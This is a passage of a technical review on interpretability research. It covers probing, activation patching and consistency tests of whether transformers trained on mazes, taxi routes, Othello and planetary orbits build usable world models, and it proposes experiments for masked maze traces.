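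A different approach is to remove the position and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with grammatical information in BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, edited the hidden states to remove the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

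Removing directions does damage regardless of what information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
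| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe detected the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the baseline, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer, since this experiment edited only the last one. For fine-grained grammatical categories, the procedure removed 585 directions and lowered BERT's accuracy by 82 points. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 38 points, so without this control, the effect of removing grammatical information would have been overestimated.

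In another control, they gave the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy mostly recovered, but it reached only 74% when the property was grammatical relations between words, so removing those relations had probably removed other useful information too.

For BAGEL, each round would remove at most ten of the 3,584 directions, five for the column and five for the row. If the model then chose worse moves than after the removal of random directions, it would probably be using the position. But the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and the probe in the maze experiment was nonlinear, so researchers would have to train a new two-layer probe on the edited states to check that the position was gone. Removal is also a less specific test than a swap, because researchers can predict that the model will do worse but not which wrong move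 it will make.

### Editing the map in models trained on mazes

Wu and colleagues report no intervention on the masked coordinates, and no later study appears to have done one as of early December 2026. The nearest evidence in mazes comes from small transformers that receive the maze as text. The text is a shuffled list of connections between neighbouring cells, followed by the start and the goal. The model then writes the path one cell at a time.

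Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict the walls around every cell from the hidden state of a single token, which marks the start of the path. In their best model, which had 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, the probes worked best at layer 2 and could reconstruct most of the maze. The scores are somewhat inflated because the outer walls are always present, so in a six-by-six maze, 24 of the 144 probes can be right every time by predicting "wall".

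The model wrote exactly the right path for 82.4% of new six-by-six mazes. Its paths reached the goal in 99.2% of these mazes, but some passed through walls. On seven-by-seven mazes, its paths reached the goal in 98.4% of cases, but only 29.3% were correct. A smaller model, trained only to follow corridors without forks, never developed a clear linear map.

In the successful model, the map became easier to decode at about the same time in training as the model got better at solving mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the model uses the map. Both changes could have had a common cause. In their poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, they list finding out whether the map plays a causal role as a next step.

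Much of the same team took that step a year later in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), which studied two six-layer models with about 19 million parameters each. "Stan" solved 96.6% of mazes and "Terry" 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they represent the order of tokens. Stan learned a separate vector for each place in the text, while Terry used a method based on relative distance.

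In the list of connections, a semicolon follows each pair of cells. Some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, copied both cells into the hidden state at the semicolon. Three of the eight heads in Stan's first layer did this, as did all four in Terry's. Much like a placeholder in a masked trace, the semicolon has no content of its own, but the models used it to store part of the map.

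To find the stored connections, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. It doesn't need labels, so it can find features nobody thought to look for. The researchers then used small decision trees to identify which features indicated each connection. Terry had one feature per connection, while Stan had one specific to each connection and another shared by all of them, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models along a single probe direction had failed.

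The researchers then tested 200 examples for each connection. To add a connection, they set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value seen in a small sample of mazes. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the model's path fitted the changed maze.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did. Stan's failures on removal are weak evidence about how it uses the map, because the mazes in that test had one more connection than the training mazes, and Stan couldn't handle the longer text even before the edit. Spies and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. Alternatively, the model may keep several copies of a connection, in which case adding one copy might be enough to open a passage, but closing it would require removing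 them all.

These edits are good evidence that the models use a map of the maze. They don't show that a model tracks a traveller, because the map stays the same throughout and the models write down every cell they visit, so the current position is always the last cell in the text.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the problem of tracking a moving position, with probes on a language model that acts in grid worlds. Two-layer probes found 72% to 100% of the cells occupied by the agent, depending on grid size, but did poorly on walls. In the maze transformers, by contrast, the map was the easiest part to decode. Decoding alone does not show whether the agent's moves depend on the decoded position.

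*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes the design most like a test of masked coordinates. Each state in its task has a visible coordinate and a hidden bit, and a fixed rule determines how every move changes both. The researchers change only the hidden bit and test whether the model updates the edited state by the rule. A similar test in the invented maze would change the model's position at one blank and probe the next. If the position is changed to (4, 3) and the next move is to the right, the probe should find (5, 3). This would test whether the model updates the edited position, which a change in its next move alone cannot show.

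### How a successful edit can mislead

When swapping a hidden state changes the model's answer, the information in the new state isn't always the cause. *Causal Tongue-Tie* tested 42 questions that the model got wrong in the yes-or-no format. Replacing a hidden state with one from a question the model got right corrected 57.1% of the answers, while using a state from a random question corrected 31.0%. With only two possible answers, almost any disruption will sometimes produce the right one. The same could happen with the swap in the invented maze, which also compares only two directions.

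Trying many edits makes this problem worse. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took hidden states from written solutions to school-level maths problems and inserted them into runs where the model had to answer directly. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved only 8.7% of the problems directly, but at least one insertion led to the right answer on 99.5% of them. However, they tried every token of the written solution at about half of the model's layers, or about 1,600 attempts for a 100-token solution. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still worked. The content of the states clearly mattered, but the 99.5% figure greatly overstates how reliably a single state carries the solution.

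Researchers should therefore use separate mazes to choose the layer for a swap, as they do for a probe. They also need control swaps that should have no effect, such as one from a donor at the same cell. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio models handle tone of voice, used a swap at the first layer as such a control and found almost no effect.

#### A direction that the model doesn't normally use

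Edits along a single direction have a less obvious problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show it with a network that simply returns its input $x$. The network has three hidden units and computes

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first unit contains $x$ but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

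Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. But this edit uses the information in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which is never active in a normal run, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network stores its input in that direction. Patching along a probe direction for maze positions could change the output in the same way, if the direction combines position information that the model ignores with a direction that it doesn't normally use.

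The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for single directions along which an edit would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They scored each edit by the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that it removed, so at 100% the model has no preference between the names on average.

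| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction inside the eighth layer's feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole of that part | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the hidden state after that layer | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token separately. Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in it had a sizeable effect, but patching all of it slightly strengthened the right answer. This mismatch is a warning sign because patching all of it also patches that direction. When they removed the component of the direction that later computation ignores, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same test on a direction in the hidden state reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They conclude that edits to the hidden state passed between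 layers are less prone to the illusion, which is encouraging for maze experiments because the position probes read these states.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024; not the Wu of the maze study) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that information in a network is often spread over directions that later layers partly ignore, so removing the ignored component can weaken a good edit. When they remove that component from $h_3$, the direction that actually carries the input in the three-unit network, the output after patching is only 1.8 instead of 5.

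That example depends on using the remaining component at its reduced length. If the component is first rescaled to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the network has only one output and both directions leave the same component. The small network therefore illustrates well how an edit can mislead, but it is a poor example of how to detect a misleading edit.

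The reply is more convincing about measurement. Wu, Geiger and colleagues treat an edit that changes 4.2% of answers as finding nothing. A drop in the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of its preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one decision, and that three parts that each removed half of the preference would reliably reverse it. A maze study should report both the recovered fraction and how often the chosen move changes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise a related experiment that learned a direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Directions for maze positions should be learned from many mazes and work on new ones.

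### How a failed edit can mislead

Even if the swap leaves the move unchanged, the model may still use the position. It could keep a copy at another token, such as the word "reach" just before the blank, and later tokens can attend to that copy instead of the edited one. Other parts of the model can also compensate when an edit disrupts the usual ones. And BAGEL still has the picture as input, so it could recompute the original position from the start and the directions in the text.

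*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows how much the choice of token can matter. The study examined how models prepare words they will write later by patching hidden states at the last word of a line and at the line break after it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word affected the later text, but patching the line break did not. In Gemma-3-27B, the effective place to patch moved from the word to the line break at around layer 30. A maze experiment that edits only the placeholder could similarly miss the position if the model stores it at another token.

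Patching every token makes the result hard to interpret. In *Represented but Ignored*, patching the whole sequence sometimes pushed the answer in the wrong direction, while patching the answer token had a consistent effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that a patch can transfer several correlated variables at once. In a maze, it would transfer the start, the goal and the planned route along with the position. A reasonable compromise between patching too few tokens and patching all of them is to patch the words of the sentence that ends in the blank, at the chosen layer and all later ones.

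In the lock study, answers about the state and choices of command depended on different parts of the prompt, so the model's stated position is not a substitute for its next move. An edit might change the listed waypoints without affecting the moves, or the reverse.

Before concluding anything from a failed edit, researchers should run the probe again on the words after the blank. If the probe still finds (2, 3), the model has kept or recovered the old position, and the edit is a weak test of whether the model uses the decoded position. If the probe finds (4, 3) in all those words and the model still goes left, the model probably doesn't use the decoded position to choose that move.

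## Whether the internal state is one consistent model or many local rules

If an edit to the decoded position changes a maze model's next move in the right way, the model uses that position. It could still compute the position with one general rule, such as "go in this direction until a wall blocks the way", or with a separate local rule for each of the 200 straight moves in a five-by-five grid.

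In five-by-five mazes, probes and edits would succeed whether the internal state is one consistent model or many local rules. But a six-by-six grid has 360 straight moves, and a model with only the 200 local rules for the five-by-five grid would have no rule for the other 160. People disagree about whether a model with only local rules has a world model.

### Use or consistency

One view is that an internal state counts as a world model if the model uses it. Beckmann and colleagues apply two conditions from philosophy to the taxi model: its internal states must have the same structure as the world, and the model must use that structure. On this view, navigation errors don't show that the model lacks a correct map, since a driver who knows every street in Manhattan can still lose count of the blocks in fog. Finding local rules inside a model doesn't show that it lacks a world model either,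 because any computation looks like a set of local steps when examined closely. By this standard, the model with 200 rules has a world model of five-by-five mazes.

The opposing view defines a state as a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to the future. If two routes end in the same cell, the same moves are available from there, so a model that continues differently after the two routes isn't relying on the position alone. The practical argument is that people want world models because they should work in untested situations, and a model that fails at the first detour doesn't offer that, whatever a probe finds in it.

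*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives a strict version of the consistency standard. A model is "sound" if its next move is valid after every valid sequence of moves that can be continued. A single counterexample shows that a model is not sound, so researchers can search for difficult sequences instead of sampling typical ones.

### Two routes to one cell

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests for consistency. Both assume a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and a maze meets these conditions.

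An example maze has two rows, and every move goes one cell. The cells (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) form a loop. From (2, 2), a corridor leads right through (3, 2) and (4, 2) to a dead end at (5, 2).

The compression test compares two histories that lead to the same state. From (1, 1), both "right, down" and "down, right" lead to (2, 2), so a model should accept the same continuations after each, such as "right, right, right". If it accepts a continuation after only one history, it has not treated the two as the same state.

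The distinction test compares histories that lead to different states. The cells (3, 2) and (4, 2) both allow only left and right, so checking the next move can't tell them apart. Two moves can, because "right, right" and "left, up" are possible from (3, 2) but not from (4, 2). Let $L_m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after history $s$, meaning that it gives every move in them a probability above 1%. If $s_1$ ends at (3, 2) and $s_2$ at (4, 2), both of these continuations should be in

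$$L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2)$$

which is the set that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Recall is the share of the true differences that the model captures. If it captures only "right, right", its recall on these two is 50%. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 that ends only when the board is full to show why longer continuations matter. Consider a program that picks columns at random and uses no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, columns are rarely full, so the program's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, but its recall on the distinction test is zero.

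### Taxi rides with detours

Vafa and colleagues trained models on three kinds of taxi ride: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. To test detours, they replaced some of each model's moves with random legal ones. The table gives percentages.

| Training rides | Next move legal | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, detours at 1% of moves | Valid rides, detours at 75% of moves |
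|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 69 | 0 |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 74 |

Without detours, 96% to 99% of rides were valid. The shortest-route model shows that a decodable position can be fragile. Its training rides average about 40 moves, so detours at 1% of moves should affect about a third of similar rides. At that rate, the share of valid rides fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour nearly always made the model fail.

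The random-walk model was much more robust to detours. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but the random-walk model still completed 97% of rides when random detours replaced half its moves. It completed 51% when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest.

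Othello models showed a similar contrast. The original Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 98% on compression and 100% on distinction recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal under detours. A copy trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%, and only 5% of its games stayed legal with random detours at 10% of moves. Vafa attributes the difference to random play, which shows the full range of possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid.

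#### What the taxi tests measure

Beckmann and colleagues object that a model can fail the compression test for reasons other than a faulty map. They examined 146 pairs of rides in the random-walk model and found that both rides in each pair decoded to the correct shared intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, on long and unfamiliar continuations. When they moved the goal farther away and left the opening routes unchanged, compression fell from 98% to 17%, yet the shared intersection remained decodable in 99.8% of cases. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reduces this problem by choosing test rides that don't require planning further ahead than the training rides did.

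The compression score is also strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations per pair and failed the pair if even one disagreed. If disagreements were spread evenly, a rate of 2.3% per continuation would fail about half the pairs, since $0.977^{30} \approx 0.5$. But they report that the number of samples made little difference, so the disagreements are probably concentrated in particular pairs.

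These objections help the random-walk model more than the other models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-route model, but nearly all of them from the random-walk model. The behavioural tests therefore identified models with poor maps, but couldn't show whether a given failure came from a faulty map or from the model losing track of its position on the map.

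### Planets and the wrong law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests consistency on new tasks. Its "inductive bias probe" fine-tunes the whole model on a small set of labels that depend only on the true state, then checks how the model labels other inputs, instead of training a classifier on hidden states. In a maze, researchers could give every cell a random colour, fine-tune the model on the colours at the end of a few traces, and ask for the colour at the end of new ones. If the model organises what it learns by position, it should give the same colour for two routes to the same cell.

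Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To see what law the model had learned, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true state led to Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

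Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the model received coordinates. Each axis was divided into 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the input indicated which values were close together. A linear readout recovered position from the token vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and the model needs distances to compute gravity. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and showed the model only the most recent positions. The model then developed representations of Newtonian force. When given a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past orbit and continued the curve, much as Kepler had done.

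The probe that Vafa and colleagues used can only reject the world model that researchers propose. They were looking for Newtonian forces, but an ellipse is also a coherent model of an orbit. Similarly, a maze model might consistently track how far along its route it is and still do badly on a test of whether it represents cells. However, Liu and colleagues had to change the set-up to get Newtonian forces, so their result also supports the point that accurate prediction alone doesn't produce them.

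A second objection is that the probe tests how a model learns a new task, and a model may use a state for its original task but fail to reuse it for another. One test measured how consistently fine-tuned transformers gave the same label to Othello transcripts that lead to the same board, where 1 is a perfect score. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without pretraining scored 0.71 after the same fine-tuning. So pretraining did not make the transformer more likely to group games by board on a new task, which is compatible with the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to choose its moves.

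Vafa and colleagues also found that models tend to group boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the taxi model too, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations. They consider this useful because if the model confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal. The model can then recover its true position from the positions it held a few moves earlier.

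### Local rules inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT passes the consistency tests, yet it seems to consist largely of local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined its neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward part of each layer. Roughly, one early rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's discs if the latest move was A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belongs to the player about to move, and later layers correct the mistake. The decoded colour of a square often changes back and forth between layers, as one would expect if many fallible rules together determine the answer.

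Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and the researchers found neurons in three of the later layers that matched 75% of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are almost never legal early in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the model is "just a bag of independent heuristics", but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

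In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with the trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

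They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that carry disc flips from move to move and don't follow rules of this kind.

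#### Why the rules need a board

Local rules and a decodable board are compatible because the rules use the board's state as input and update it. "B4 is not empty" is a fact about the board, and "mark B4 as the opponent's" is an update to it. Singh and colleagues describe the early layers as building the board and the later ones as applying rules for legal moves. A rule in a later layer doesn't depend on which earlier rules marked B4. That is why a probe can find the board and editing it changes the model's moves.

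Having many rules may also be a good way to use eight layers. The finished board exists only in the later layers, so the early layers can't use the one from the previous move. As one reader commented under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, they have to work with partial information, such as guesses that are probably right. Another reader compared the model to a circuit that adds numbers. Each part performs a trivial operation on a few bits and looks nothing like an algorithm for addition, but the circuit adds correctly. On this argument, the important question is whether a short description could generate all the rules.

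All 200 local rules for a five-by-five maze can be summarized as "go until a wall blocks the way". But the model may not have learned that summary, even if a researcher can see it. If it learned each rule separately, it can't produce the 160 additional rules that a six-by-six maze needs.

### Other formats and larger maps

A consistent model of a maze should also not depend much on how the maze is written down. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on the same mazes, written both as a list of connected cells and as a grid of characters. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better with the list.

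| Maze size | List of connections | Grid of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 86% | 34% |
| 6×6 | 78% | 28% |
| 7×7 | 80% | 16% |
| 8×8 | 52% | 16% |
| 9×9 | 42% | 14% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek's chat model showed a similar gap, but GPT-5 mini scored about 30% on the smallest mazes in either format. The researchers conclude that such models don't build robust spatial world models. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, as they partly acknowledge, because they tested only behaviour. A model may track a position well once it knows which cells are connected, but fail to work out those connections from rows of characters. The scoring also accepted only the reference path, although the mazes contained loops and could have several valid routes. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

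*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to masking. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 FrozenLake maps from 3×3 to 6×6, with different kinds of written reasoning. They then tested it on maps from 7×7 to 10×10 in which the goal was farther away than in any training map. The input listed the coordinates of the player, goal and holes.

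| Written reasoning | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, distant goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 7% |
| Prose about each move, no coordinates | 91% | 9% |
| Coordinates after each move | 93% | 75% |
| Prose and coordinates | 95% | 83% |
| Steps of the A\* search algorithm | 98% | 74% |

Leaving the coordinates out of the prose lowered accuracy by only four percentage points on maps of familiar sizes, but by 74 points on larger maps. The larger drop is the strongest available reason to doubt that equal accuracy on small mazes shows a reliable unwritten state. The comparison isn't a masking experiment, though, because the prose traces had no placeholders and the coordinate traces repeated the whole map, including the holes, after each move.

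LatentUM plans from a picture of the map and, after each move, represents the new situation with a few internal visual tokens instead of words or coordinates. In the comparison by Neuhaus and colleagues, it too failed on most larger maps with distant goals, solving only 4% of them, compared with 99% of maps of familiar sizes. Its picture input may explain part of the difference, since models that read pictures did worse throughout the study.

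Newer models do better. Without any fine-tuning, the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 solved 98% of the small maps and 78% of the larger ones with distant goals. The four-billion-parameter version reached 97% and 90% after fine-tuning on traces with coordinates.

The Qwen2.5 model trained on prose and coordinates also did poorly on routes with many turns, even on maps of familiar sizes. It solved only 6% of these maps when the shortest route had five turns, and none when it had eight. Training on another 1,000 maps with winding routes improved its results considerably, so it probably didn't have a general method for every kind of map before that.

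### Tests for masked traces

Testing BAGEL on new five-by-five mazes from the same generator as its training mazes can't show whether it has one general rule or many local ones. Wu and colleagues trained it on 8,448 mazes. If a typical route has six moves, the training set contains about 50,000 moves, or an average of about 250 examples for each of the 200 possible straight moves in the grid. A new maze arranges the same moves in a new order, so both kinds of rule give the same positions.

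Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of T5, an older language model, on mazes of different sizes. On new 5×5 mazes, a copy trained on 5×5 mazes solved 81% and a copy trained on 9×9 mazes solved 78%. On 9×9 mazes, the first copy solved 9% and the second solved 54%. Testing only on 5×5 mazes would have made the two copies look about equally capable.

#### Larger mazes

A larger maze picture also changes the cells' image coordinates, so a model might fail because it has never had to write those numbers. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided a similar problem by placing their small training maps at random positions inside a ten-by-ten map. Researchers could do the same with mazes, so that every coordinate appears in training, then test the model on routes that cross the whole grid.

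Researchers should run the same test on the model trained on full traces. If both models' scores fall from 70% to 40%, the drop isn't specific to the unwritten position. If the full-trace model falls only to 60% and the masked model to 20%, the unwritten position probably explains the larger drop. Researchers could then add the vector for the correct cell to the masked model's hidden states after every move, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model. If the moves improved, the masked model could still use a position in the larger maze but had been failing to track it.

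#### Detours and repeated visits

The published maze trace goes to the goal without detours. If the other training traces do too, they resemble shortest taxi routes more than random walks, and detours are likely to be hard for the model. A useful detour is short enough to keep the whole trace within the length seen in training. In the sample maze, the traveller could go down from the start at (2, 1) into the dead end, come back up, and then follow the usual route.

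This also gives two histories that lead to the same cell, which is otherwise impossible in a maze without loops. At the second visit to (2, 1), the probe should decode the same cell as at the first, and the model should accept the same moves. In mazes with loops, researchers can compare two direct routes to a cell. They can also swap the hidden states at the two placeholders, which should leave the next moves unchanged. Swapping in a hidden state from a different cell should change the next moves. This control is needed because an edit that has no effect would also leave them unchanged.

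The best pairs for the distinction test are different cells with the same open directions. If the maze model groups cells by their open directions, much as the taxi and Othello models group states by their possible next moves, then when the probe errs, it should usually mistake one such cell for another. An average accuracy of 95% could hide this pattern. The next move would often still be possible after such an error, so the test has to follow the route for several moves.

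#### Altered rules

Changing how movement works can separate general rules from local ones without a larger grid. Potapov's prediction tasks include mazes with rivers that carry the player. A masked trace could add a river cell that always pushes the traveller one cell down, with the rule stated in the question. Potapov treats any accuracy below 100% as a sign that a model hasn't fully learned the rules and may have memorised local transitions. This is too strict, since the taxi model made mistakes despite having a good map.

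How the new rule generalizes is more informative than a perfect score. Researchers could fine-tune the model on a few hundred traces with rivers only in the first three columns, then test it with rivers in the last two. If the model has one rule for rivers, the probe should decode the traveller's position in those last columns as one cell below the river cell, but if it learned a separate rule for each cell, the decoded position should still be the river cell.
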